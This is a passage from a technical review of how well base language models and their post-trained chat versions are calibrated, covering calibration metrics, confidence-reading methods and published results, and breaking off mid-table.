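# Calibration of chat models and their base models on unfamiliar tasks

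## What is being compared, and how is calibration measured?

Calibration measures how closely a predictor's confidence matches how often it is right. For example, a weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she gave a 70% chance of rain. A large language model is a neural network that produces text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). If it is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers to which it gives 70% confidence are correct. Good calibration helps a user, or a program that acts on the output, decide which answers to check. Since 2022, researchers have reported that models trained only to predict text are often well calibrated, and that the further training that turns them into assistants tends to make them overconfident. It is still unclear how widespread this loss of calibration is, especially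 on tasks that the further training never covered.

### From base model to chat model

Developers build an assistant in stages. In the first, pretraining, they train a network to assign high probability to the token that comes next in a very large body of text, much of it from the web. The result is a base model, which continues documents. It answers questions mainly because answers tend to follow questions in text.

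All later training is called post-training. It usually starts with instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce an example response to each prompt. Preference optimization comes next and trains the model to produce responses that people prefer to the alternatives. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model that predicts which response people would choose. They then adjust the language model, often with an algorithm called PPO, until its responses score highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on ranked pairs of responses, without a reward model. Many recent models also go through reinforcement learning on checkable answers, which rewards final answers that pass an automatic test, such as sums that match the answer key or programs that run correctly.

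A chat model is a post-trained model meant to answer users. Comparing one with its base model usually means changing both the training and the input format, because developers wrap a chat model's input in a chat template, markup that divides a conversation into user and assistant messages. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) separates the two effects by testing three variants on the same questions: the base model, the chat model with the base model's plain prompt, and the chat model inside its template. According to the paper, earlier studies always tested chat models inside the template, so the losses in calibration they found combine the effects of training and markup.

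### Calibration, ECE, Brier score and AUROC

In the formal definition that Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, use, a model is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level p between 0 and 1,

$$P(\text{answer is correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

Calibration is a property of groups of answers. Whether a single answer is right or wrong does not show if 80% was the proper confidence, but given 100 answers at 80%, one can count whether about 80 are right. Calibration is also separate from accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, give the example of a model that assigns 70% confidence to every answer and is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help identify which answers are wrong.

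A finite test cannot check every value of p, so researchers sort the answers into bins of similar confidence. A reliability diagram plots the accuracy in each bin against its average confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence. The diagram does not show how many answers each bin contains, as Zhu and colleagues warn, so a point far from the diagonal may be based on only a few questions.

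The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average gap between accuracy and confidence, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here N is the number of answers, M the number of bins and B_m the set of answers in bin m. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 90% confidence to 60 answers, of which 45 are right, and 60% confidence to the other 40, of which 24 are right. Accuracy is 75% in the first bin, a gap of 0.15, and 60% in the second, where there is no gap. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

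The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (\hat{p}_i - y_i)^2$$

On the same 100 answers, the Brier score is 0.222, not much better than the 0.25 that would result from giving 50% confidence every time. The score depends both on calibration and on how well the confidences separate right answers from wrong ones. Changing every 90% confidence to 75% would reduce the ECE to zero, but the Brier score would only fall to 0.2085 because the confidences would still separate right answers from wrong ones poorly.

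That ability to separate is discrimination, and its usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve):

$$\text{AUROC} = P(\text{confidence in a random right answer} > \text{confidence in a random wrong answer})$$

with ties counting one half. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. The example scores about 0.58, both before and after the correction from 90% to 75%, because the correction leaves the order of the answers alone. (Temperature scaling, a common repair that divides all of a model's raw scores by one constant, likewise acts mainly on the size of the confidences and much less on their order.)

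A model can have a perfect ECE without distinguishing its correct answers from its incorrect ones. If it assigned 69% confidence, the overall accuracy in the example, to all 100 answers, its ECE would be zero and its AUROC would be 0.5. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) make the same point in *Just Ask for Calibration* with a system that guesses at random between two options and always reports 50% confidence. A report that post-training "harms calibration" can therefore mean that the confidences became too high or that they stopped tracking correctness, and readers need at least two of the three scores to tell which.

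### Four ways to read a model's confidence

All of these scores require a confidence for each answer and a judgment of whether the answer is correct. Researchers have to choose how to obtain the confidence from a language model, and most of the literature uses one of four methods. The prompts below apply each method to the same question.

| Reading | Example prompt | What counts as the confidence |
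|---|---|---|
| Answer-token probability | What is the capital of Australia? (A) Sydney (B) Canberra (C) Melbourne (D) Perth. Answer: | The probability of the label "B" as the next token |
| P(True) | What is the capital of Australia? Proposed answer: Canberra. Is this (A) true or (B) false? | The probability of the label for "true" |
| Stated confidence | What is the capital of Australia? Add your confidence from 0 to 100. | The number in the reply |
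| Sampling-based confidence | What is the capital of Australia? (put to the model 20 times) | The share of replies that mean "Canberra" |

The most direct measure of a model's confidence is the probability it assigns to the answer token, but this works only where a single token stands for a whole answer. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) insist that the prompt list the answer options with letters. Otherwise the model spreads its probability over paraphrases such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", and the probability of any one wording has little to do with the chance that the answer is right.

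P(True) avoids this problem by showing the model a finished answer and asking whether it is correct. The answer may be one of the test's listed options or one the model has just generated. Kadavath and colleagues call the method self-evaluation because the model can be judging its own answer.

Stated confidence, also called verbalized confidence, can be measured without access to a model's probabilities, so it suits commercial models that do not reveal them. If the model states its confidence as a phrase, researchers have to convert the phrase to a number, and the measured calibration error partly reflects errors in that conversion. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense space seven phrases evenly from "very low" at 0 to "very high" at 1. Tian and colleagues took their values from a survey of 123 people and, in a second version, from the accuracy of the answers given with each phrase on held-out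 questions.

Sampling-based confidence suits free-form answers. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sample many replies to each question and use another language model to reduce each reply to a short canonical answer, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. They take the share of replies in the largest group as the confidence. The number of samples limits the resolution of this measure. Tian and colleagues use ten, so their confidence values can differ only in steps of ten percentage points. They also use a GPT model to judge whether a reply matches the reference answer, so the judge's errors show up as miscalibration in the model being tested.

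The four readings can give different results for the same model. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a chat model may have poorly calibrated answer-token probabilities but reasonably calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse. A finding about one reading therefore needs a separate test before it can be applied to the others.

### What counts as out of domain

A task is out of domain when a given round of training, or a given correction, did not cover it. The literature uses the phrase in three senses. The whole task may be new, as when researchers fit a confidence estimate on trivia questions and then apply it to computer programs. The subject may be new while the task stays the same. MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, allows such comparisons between, say, law and physics. Or only the answer format may be new. Kadavath and colleagues tried a small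 change of this kind when they replaced the last option of each question with "none of the above".

Splitting results by subject matters because calibration holds only relative to a particular set of questions. Suppose a model gives 70% confidence on every question and gets 80% of the history questions and 60% of the physics questions right. It is perfectly calibrated on an equal mix of the two, but ten points underconfident on history and ten points overconfident on physics. A model can therefore have a good ECE on a broad benchmark and be poorly calibrated in every field the benchmark contains.

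It is harder to determine which tasks are unfamiliar to a language model. Kadavath and colleagues, for example, trained a model to output P(IK), the probability that it will answer a question correctly, estimated before it proposes any answer. They used only trivia questions for this training, then tested the model "out of distribution" on tasks that included arithmetic, story completion and Python functions. But about 10% of the underlying models' pretraining text was code, so the model was already very familiar with Python even though the P(IK) training had not included it.

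Most benchmarks raise the same difficulty because their questions resemble material on the public web, and some may appear there word for word. A benchmark can therefore be new to post-training without being new to pretraining. Nakkiran and colleagues' theory of why base models are calibrated requires the model to be close to optimal on each benchmark separately, which they consider plausible if the benchmark resembles a reasonably large part of the pretraining data. For closed models, outsiders often cannot establish what post-training covered either, because the developer does not publish the training data.

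A chat model and its base model share the same pretraining, so in a comparison between them, "unfamiliar" can usually mean only "unfamiliar to post-training". If the chat model is worse calibrated on a subject, the subject's absence from the pretraining text is not a good explanation, since the base model's training lacked it too.

### Why ECE figures from different papers rarely match

Two papers can both report an ECE on MMLU with ten bins and still measure different quantities. The largest discrepancy comes from which probabilities they include in the sum. Zhu and colleagues score only the model's top answer, while Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense score the probability of every option.

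A model's ECE can depend on whether it is computed from the top answer alone or from every option. Suppose a model on a four-option test always puts 90% on its top answer and splits the remaining 10% evenly, and the top answer is right 75% of the time. The ECE computed from the top answer is 0.15. When every option is scored, a quarter of the entries have a gap of 0.15 between confidence and accuracy. The other three quarters have a confidence of 3.3% and are right 8.3% of the time, a gap of 0.05. The ECE is then 0.075, half as large. Kadavath and colleagues plot all options in their charts but compute the ECE from the top answer, and they also note that this makes the number larger.

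One can calculate calibration error across all options by pooling their probabilities, or calculate it separately for each label and average the results. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019) proposed the second method and called it static calibration error, though others call it class-wise ECE. Calculating the error separately prevents overconfidence in option A from cancelling underconfidence in option D.

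ECE also depends on how predictions are binned. Equal-width bins divide the scale from 0 to 1 into intervals of the same size, while equal-count (or "equal-mass") bins each hold the same number of predictions. Neural networks tend to be very confident, so one or two equal-width bins near the top often contribute most of the ECE, as Nixon and colleagues observe. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) computed both versions from the same answers and stated confidences on MMLU. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the ECE was 0.082 with equal-width bins and 0.051 with equal-count bins. For Meta's Llama-4-Maverick, the figures were 0.115 and 0.078. Going from 10 to 20 equal-width bins raised the ECE to 0.102 for GPT-5.2 and 0.145 for Llama-4-Maverick. These shifts are as large as some of the before-and-after effects that researchers want to detect.

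Neither kind of bin gives the true error. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes the fixed-bin estimate as a lower bound, whereas *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that binned ECE can be too high. The estimate can be too low when a wide bin contains both overconfident and underconfident answers, because their errors cancel. It can be too high when a bin contains few answers, because random variation looks like calibration error. For example, if a perfectly calibrated model gives 50% confidence to each of ten answers, the number correct will differ from five by more than one on average, an apparent gap of about 12 points. The 2020 study found that equal-count bins are generally the less biased of the two kinds. Noise matters most in small test sets, such as a single MMLU subject.

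Some papers depart further from the standard formula. Tian and colleagues define ECE with a squared gap, which would change the worked example's result from 0.09 to 0.0135. The "AUC" in their tables summarizes how accurate a model is when it answers only the share of questions it is most confident about, and is not the AUROC. Nakkiran and colleagues use SmoothECE, a variant that replaces hard bin edges with smoothing.

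An ECE of 0.05 in one paper and 0.10 in another is weak evidence about which model is better calibrated. It is much safer to compare a base model with its chat model within one paper, on the same questions with the same scoring. Even then, the direction of the result can depend on the metric. Oh and Hwang (2024), in *Does Alignment Tuning Really Break LLMs' Internal Confidence?*, found model-task pairs for which ECE fell after post-training while static calibration error rose or barely changed.

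## How well calibrated are base models on tasks they were not trained for?

Base models are usually well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when the options are lettered and one of them is correct. The evidence is more mixed for multi-step reasoning problems, questions with up to ten options, and answers the model has to write out in words. These tasks are new to a base model only in the sense that it was trained to predict the next token, since the pretraining text may well contain similar questions.

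### Lettered options, true/false and "none of the above"

In the best-known tests, from 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied four base models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They tested the models on every multiple-choice task in BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks from many contributors, and on four other question sets: MMLU, TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), QuALITY (questions about long passages) and LogiQA (logic problems). Each prompt labelled the options with letters, and a model's confidence in an option was the probability it assigned to that option's letter.

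The largest models were well calibrated on these tests, including LogiQA, which was hard for them, and TruthfulQA, which is somewhat adversarial. Calibration improved with model size in almost all cases, and it also improved when the prompt contained five worked examples. Those examples came from the same test as the question, and for BIG-bench from the same subtask, so they showed the model what the task looked like. The results without examples are therefore better evidence about unfamiliar tasks, and Kadavath and colleagues typically found good calibration there too.

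Calibration depended heavily on whether the answer options were lettered. It was poorer in BIG-bench's default format, which lists the options without letters and requires the model to write out the full text of its choice.

Kadavath and colleagues plotted each BIG-bench task's ECE against its accuracy, rescaled so that 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and saw no noticeable correlation. Low accuracy on a task was therefore not a sign of poor calibration on it, even though larger models were both more accurate and better calibrated. Calibration was good on average, but the paper's appendix shows several large tasks with fairly bad calibration.

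Replacing the last option with "none of the above", which makes sense for the vast majority of MMLU questions, caused a much clearer failure. Accuracy dropped sharply. Calibration was much worse on the new option than on the ordinary option (D), because even the 52-billion-parameter model chose "none of the above" too rarely. Twenty worked examples did not fix this. To use "none of the above" properly, a model has to judge whether the most plausible of the other options is actually right, and good calibration at picking the most plausible option evidently did not carry over to that judgment.

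The true/false experiment complicates that explanation. Here Kadavath and colleagues took the correct answer to each question and one wrong option picked at random, showed the model one at a time, and asked whether it was true. The 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated on this task for most of the range, on BIG-bench and similarly on MMLU. It was overconfident near the extremes, where it was wrong more often than its near-certain probabilities implied. So the model could judge single answers reasonably well, yet it did not use that ability when "none of the above" called for it. (A randomly chosen wrong option is often easy to reject. Judging an answer that the model itself has produced is harder, and is a separate question.)

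### Low calibration error with and without knowledge

In 2023, Zhu and colleagues tracked calibration during pretraining. They used Pythia, a family of eight base models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same text in the same order. Pythia's developers also published checkpoints, which are copies of the models saved during training, and Zhu and colleagues tested a series of these for the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

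The study used three tasks. In the first, the model predicted a token at a random position in held-out text from the Pile, Pythia's training dataset. In the second, it predicted the first token of a name or other entity in a Wikipedia passage, which tested factual memory. The third, MMLU with five worked examples, was the only one far from the training task.

On ordinary next-token prediction, every model had an ECE below 0.1, and size made little difference. The ECE fell quickly early in training, then stayed low while accuracy kept rising. On tests of facts, both accuracy and calibration depended more strongly on size. Checkpoints from the first thousand training steps had near-zero accuracy at every level of confidence.

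On MMLU, all eight models scored only slightly better than chance, which is 25% with four options, but ECE fell steadily from the smallest model to the largest. ECE also fell during training while accuracy barely changed, except at the final checkpoint, where ECE rose. Zhu and colleagues tentatively attribute that rise to overfitting. The larger models were better calibrated because their confidences fell in a lower and narrower range, closer to their poor accuracy, and not because they had learned the answers.

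Zhu and colleagues suggest that the larger models may be more aware of their own limits. That is possible, but a low ECE can't show it, because a model that gave each of the four options about 25% on every question would also have an ECE close to zero. Only a measure of discrimination could show such awareness.

Zhu and colleagues found the downward trend with size in three of four further model families: Meta's OPT and LLaMA-2, and Google's FLAN-T5. The fourth, the first LLaMA family, had outliers. FLAN-T5 is instruction-tuned, so only two of the three confirmations concern base models.

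These results are now dated, because Pythia could barely do MMLU, whereas small open base models now answer about half or more of its questions correctly. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested six base models released in 2024 and 2025, using the probabilities of the answer letters. The smallest Gemma 3 model (4 billion parameters, from Google) got 49% of the questions right, and the larger Qwen3 model (30 billion, from Alibaba) got 81%. Five of the six had an ECE between 0.04 and 0.07. Unlike Pythia's, their low calibration error can't be explained by the models not knowing the answers.

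The benefit of size is much less clear in this newer set. From the smaller to the larger model, ECE fell from 0.066 to 0.057 for Llama 3.1 and from 0.043 to 0.040 for Qwen3, but rose from 0.062 to 0.103 for Gemma 3. The two decreases are too small to interpret. All six accuracies are exact multiples of 1/285, which suggests a test of 285 questions, or five per MMLU subject. With so few questions, chance alone would give a perfectly calibrated model an ECE of a few hundredths. A test that small also can't show how well calibrated these models are within any one subject.

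A recent model can have a low ECE even when it lacks the knowledge to tell right answers from wrong ones. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed the base models each option separately and asked if it was correct. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 had an ECE of only 0.021 and a Brier score of 0.188. Its judgments were no more useful than answering "25%" every time, which would give an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.1875 because one option in four is correct. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 had nearly the same ECE, 0.027, but its Brier score was 0.099, so its confidences did separate right options from wrong ones.

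*Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) also found that the probabilities of answer choices were highly calibrated for most of the models it covered. The failures it singles out on this measure were instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, not base models.

### Other languages, harder problems and written answers

Most of this evidence comes from questions in English. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, tested three base models on two translated benchmarks. GlobalMMLU covers 42 languages with four options per question, and MMLU-ProX covers 29 with up to ten. Huang, Lu and colleagues measured the probability the model assigned to the text of each candidate answer, then rescaled these probabilities to sum to one across the options.

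| Base model | GlobalMMLU accuracy | GlobalMMLU ECE | MMLU-ProX accuracy | MMLU-ProX ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (2B) | 33% | 0.051 | 14% | 0.040 |
| Mistral (7B) | 35% | 0.041 | 24% | 0.150 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 43% | 0.023 | 19% | 0.143 |

The change of language did not ruin calibration on GlobalMMLU, but accuracy was low, and the models' good ECE came partly from spreading probability across the options. Huang and colleagues report that the entropy of the probabilities, which measures how evenly a model spreads them, was between 1.6 and 1.9. Figures this large imply that the unit is bits, and an even split among four options has an entropy of 2 bits. The result is a milder version of the one for Pythia, since all three models had some relevant knowledge.

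On MMLU-ProX, two of the three models were clearly worse calibrated. The exception was Gemma 2, which was also the least accurate, scoring not far above the 10% expected from guessing among ten options. Language can't fully explain the difference between the two benchmarks, since both are multilingual and they also differ in their questions and number of options. The figures are averages over all the languages in each benchmark, so calibration could be poor in some languages even where the average is good.

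Calibration seems to be worse on hard reasoning problems. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) compared base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models on four multiple-choice tests. These were MMLU, a set of school science questions, a multiple-choice version of GSM8K (math word problems), and GPQA (graduate-level science questions designed so that looking things up helps little). ECE was substantially higher on GSM8K and GPQA than on MMLU. Müller and colleagues think the probability a model gives to an answer letter is a usable measure of confidence when the model is recalling facts, but becomes unreliable when the answer depends on a chain of steps.

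This finding describes the whole set of models, though, and is weaker evidence about base models in particular. Müller and colleagues tried four prompts and kept the one that worked best on average across the three types of model, which begins with detailed instructions that suit a chat model. With this prompt, instruction-tuned models put 99% of their probability on the four answer letters, whereas base models put only 24% there. A prompt without instructions raised the base models' share to 59%. The researchers then restricted the output to the four letters and rescaled the probabilities, so the base models' confidences may rest on a small and perhaps unrepresentative part of their predictions. Some of the error on the hard tests could come from the prompt rather than the problems.

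The comparison excludes one base model, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, because none of the four answer letters appeared among the 20 most probable next tokens, which were all that the software returned. With a different prompt, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues got 73% accuracy on MMLU from the base version of Gemma 3 at the same size. The model could evidently answer many of the questions, but the prompts that Müller and colleagues tried did not get it to reply with a letter.

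The worst figures come from intent classification, a task that isn't especially hard, in which a model names what a user wants, such as setting an alarm. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) had models write the intent's name as free text and took their confidence from the probabilities of the tokens they wrote. On 500 requests from the MASSIVE dataset, the ECE was 0.173 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model, 0.220 for the 3-billion-parameter one, and 0.396 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

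These three are probably not typical. The study compares eight base models with their instruction-tuned versions, and it highlights these three because they were the ones whose tuned versions were better calibrated. Still, the Llama figure contrasts sharply with the same base model's 0.066 on lettered MMLU questions. The two tests differ in task, format and method of computing confidence, so it is unclear which of these explains the gap. Format is a plausible cause, because Kadavath and colleagues had already found poorer calibration when models had to write out their answers.

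Nakkiran and colleagues measured confidence in free-form answers by sampling answers and grouping them by meaning. They found that even base models with a billion parameters or fewer were remarkably well calibrated, but that base models became underconfident on mathematics when they reasoned step by step before answering.

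## What did developers report about calibration before and after RLHF?

In 2022, Anthropic published a test of how RLHF affects calibration, and OpenAI published another in 2023. In both tests, the RLHF model was much worse calibrated than its base model. Only Anthropic reported trying to correct the problem, and neither company gave the subject more than a paragraph and a figure.

### Anthropic's temperature of 2.5

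Kadavath and colleagues tested Anthropic's base models and gave one paragraph of their paper to "a quick experiment" on RLHF. They plotted the calibration of a model that Anthropic had trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless, starting from the same base models, and it looked very poor. This did not surprise them, because reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's probability on whatever behaviour earns the most reward. An answer that the base model would give 70% of the time can end up with nearly all of the probability, even if the model has learned nothing new about the question.

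They then tried temperature scaling. Dividing a model's logits (its raw scores) by T has the same effect as raising each option's probability to the power 1/T and rescaling so that the results sum to one:

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

A temperature T above 1 lowers large probabilities and raises small ones. Kadavath and colleagues used T = 2.5, which is a strong correction. If a model gives 98% to one of four options and splits the rest evenly, the 98% falls to 71%, and in the same setup 90% falls to 55%. After this adjustment, the RLHF model was fairly well calibrated on three evaluations.

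The same temperature, 2.5, worked on all three evaluations, which is the most useful part of the result for unfamiliar tasks. If every task needed its own temperature, a user would have to collect questions with known answers for each new task before trusting the model's confidence on it. But Kadavath and colleagues do not explain how they chose 2.5. If they chose it using the same three evaluations, they did not test it on a task they hadn't used to choose it. They also do not name the evaluations or give the ECE before and after in the text, so readers have to judge the size of the improvement from the curves.

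The paper mentions a similar pattern in earlier Anthropic work on gender bias, where an RLHF model scored much like a base model run at a lower temperature. Both observations would make sense if RLHF had mainly sharpened the base model's existing probabilities. Adjusting a single temperature can undo that sharpening, but it does little for a model whose confidences no longer rank right answers above wrong ones.

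Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature could not fix. They said only that their result "provides hope" that good calibration can survive some kinds of fine-tuning. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) later called the case they warned about a "non-calibratable regime", which models enter as developers fine-tune them further for performance.

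### The GPT-4 figure

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) includes two reliability diagrams for GPT-4 on a subset of MMLU, one before post-training and one after. Both use the probability that the model assigned to each of the answer letters A to D. The pretrained model's bins lie almost on the diagonal, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.007. After reinforcement learning with PPO, the ECE is 0.074. According to the caption, post-training "hurts calibration significantly".

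An ECE of 0.074 understates the error in the model's top answers if OpenAI computed it over all four options for each question, as it did for the plots. An ECE of about 0.075 over all four options can go with a 15-point gap between confidence and accuracy in the top answers. A gap that large would be a serious problem for anyone who used the confidences to decide which answers to check.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested six open base models on MMLU, also scoring every option, and most had an ECE between 0.04 and 0.07. GPT-4 after post-training was therefore only slightly worse calibrated than many base models, and its ECE of 0.007 before post-training was unusually low. This comparison is rough because the two tests used different questions and prompts, and the small size of the later test probably inflated its errors. The rise in GPT-4's ECE is good evidence that post-training changed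 its confidences, but because the starting point was so exceptional, it is weaker evidence that chat models in general are badly calibrated in absolute terms.

Lower accuracy probably does not explain the change. GPT-4 averaged 73.7% before RLHF and 74.0% after it on the multiple-choice parts of the exams OpenAI used, according to 1Cademy's *Origin of GPT-4 Exam Capabilities in Pre-training*, a set of university course notes. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-4*, adds that RLHF lowers exam performance unless developers work to prevent it. If accuracy on the MMLU subset was similarly stable, the model's confidence levels must have changed.

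On TruthfulQA, the base model was only slightly more accurate than GPT-3.5, but OpenAI saw large improvements after RLHF. OpenAI did not publish a calibration plot for TruthfulQA, which would have shown how calibration changes when post-training makes a model both more accurate and more confident.

OpenAI left out several other things that a reader would need in order to interpret the result:

- It did not report whether anyone had tried a temperature. The GPT-4 figure is therefore compatible with Anthropic's finding that one number repairs most of the damage, and also with damage that no temperature could repair.
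- It showed calibration only on MMLU, and did not identify the subjects in the subset or break the result down by subject. The subset was probably not tiny, since on a few hundred questions chance alone would usually produce an ECE above 0.007.
- It gave no AUROC or Brier score, so the figure does not show how well the confidences still separated right answers from wrong ones.
- It did not describe what the post-training data contained. MMLU may have been unfamiliar to that stage of training, or the data may have included many similar questions. (OpenAI does say that it did not check the RLHF data for overlap with TruthfulQA.)

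The plots also compare the model only before and after the whole post-training process. Besides reward models fitted to human preferences, OpenAI used GPT-4 classifiers to reward the model for refusing harmful requests and answering safe ones, and it added supervised examples in areas it wanted to improve. Any of these could have contributed to the loss of calibration. In the announcement, OpenAI attributed the loss to its "current post-training process", which left open whether a later process would do better.

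### What developers have published since

We found no newer result of this kind, in which a developer compares a current frontier model with its own base model. We did not check every company's system cards (the safety reports that accompany new models), so one may exist.

Two later papers reprinted the GPT-4 plots from 2023. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) warned that the plots concern a multiple-choice test, whereas its own theory is about the text a model generates. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) used them to support the claim that base models are often calibrated while post-trained models may not be. Three of that paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, which had released several generations of newer models by then.

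Developers now publish a good deal about factual errors, which are a different subject from calibration. In the hallucinations section of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI tests the model on ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual mistake. It counts how often the model makes any error and how often it repeats the flagged one. OpenAI reports that Astra makes substantially fewer errors than an earlier chat model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web (2026) reports a drop in Astra's hallucination rate from 12.2% to 4.2%.

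Such a drop is good news for users, but it does not show whether the model's confidence matches its new error rate. Nor does a comparison between two chat models show what post-training did to either. (One table in the card has a row headed "Base Model", but this means the finished Astra without an extra set of instructions about when to ask the user for approval.)

Anthropic wants its models to be calibrated. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists calibration as a component of honesty and describes it as expressing appropriate uncertainty and not guessing when confidence is low. This describes how the model should behave in conversation. The summary lists tests for invented facts, invented inputs, false premises and giving way under pressure. It compares Mythos Preview with other Claude models.

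Independent benchmarks have moved in the same direction. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models, runs AA-Omniscience, a test that combines factual recall and hallucination into one score from −100 to +100. The best score in November 2026 was 54, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). A model's score can rise because it better predicts when it is likely to be wrong, but also because it recalls more facts.

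The gap may exist partly because the benchmarks developers compete on do not measure calibration. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for answering "I don't know", while the tenth gave partial credit. On those nine, a model scores best by always guessing, and a company can report a full set of benchmark scores without measuring confidence.

### What outsiders cannot check

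Outside researchers could fill this gap if they had the models, but at the frontier they mostly don't. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight new models from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba and OpenAI, and all of them are available only through the companies' own interfaces, with no weights to download. Without the base model, an outsider who finds that a chat model is overconfident can't tell whether post-training caused it or the base model was already overconfident.

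If the developer also withholds token probabilities, an outsider cannot reproduce even the post-RLHF half of the GPT-4 figure. Outsiders can estimate the probabilities by sampling many replies, but this works badly for very confident models. If a researcher asks the model above, which gives 98% to one option, the same question 20 times, there is about a two-in-three chance that all 20 replies will agree, making the estimated confidence 100%. No temperature can lower that estimate, because the other options have an estimated probability of zero, which rescaling leaves unchanged. Anthropic's repair therefore needs the actual probabilities, or far more samples than most researchers would pay for.

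Some newer interfaces restrict this further. Claude Fable 5.2 always reasons before it answers, and Anthropic tells developers to leave out the temperature setting, according to TecAdmin. Even where the setting is available, it is a poor substitute for the method of Kadavath and colleagues, who rescaled the model's probabilities over possible answers. Raising a reasoning model's sampling temperature also affects every token of its reasoning, so it may change how often the answer is right.

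Outsiders can still test the confidence a closed model states in words. *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025) did this for two OpenAI reasoning models. Outsiders can also test whether a model answers only when it should. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 90% confident, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty of 9 points for a mistake. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is p − 9(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 0.9. A model is overconfident if only 80% of the answers it gives under this rule are right. Both methods work without token probabilities, but comparing calibration before and after RLHF would still require access to the base model.

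Researchers can make the full comparison when a model's weights are open. Nakkiran and colleagues could test the base, instruction-tuned and DPO versions of the same 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Reasoning models are especially relevant because the frontier models of 2026 are trained with a kind of reinforcement learning that neither Anthropic's 2022 test nor the GPT-4 figure covered. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) compared four open reasoning models with their non-reasoning versions on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and estimated confidence from ten sampled answers per question.

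| Reasoning model | ECE on TriviaQA | Change from its non-reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| Z1-32B | 0.120 | −0.026 |
| DPSK-Qwen-14B | 0.127 | +0.015 |
| DeepMath-Zero | 0.156 | +0.042 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.183 | +0.073 |

Calibration got worse in three cases and better in one, and the smallest changes could be noise. The models went through different combinations of supervised training and reinforcement learning, so how much calibration changes, and perhaps whether it improves or worsens, seems to depend on the training method. It is therefore risky to assume that a closed model lost as much calibration as GPT-4 did in 2023, or that a temperature of 2.5 would restore it.

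## Does the loss appear across model families and subjects?

Post-training worsened calibration on MMLU for all six open models in the largest recent comparison, but by far more for some than for others. It is less clear whether post-training worsens calibration more on unfamiliar material. The best evidence comes from questions translated into many languages, where calibration worsened least in two of the languages the models handled worst.

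### Six open models in three conditions

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, in two sizes each. They tested every chat model twice, first with the base model's plain prompt and then inside the chat template. The plain prompt ends with "Answer:", while the template puts that word at the start of the assistant's message. They read the confidence from the answer letters and computed the ECE with ten equal-width bins.

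| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, chat, plain prompt | Accuracy, chat, template | ECE, base | ECE, chat, plain prompt | ECE, chat, template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 62.8% | 68.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 74.0% | 78.6% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
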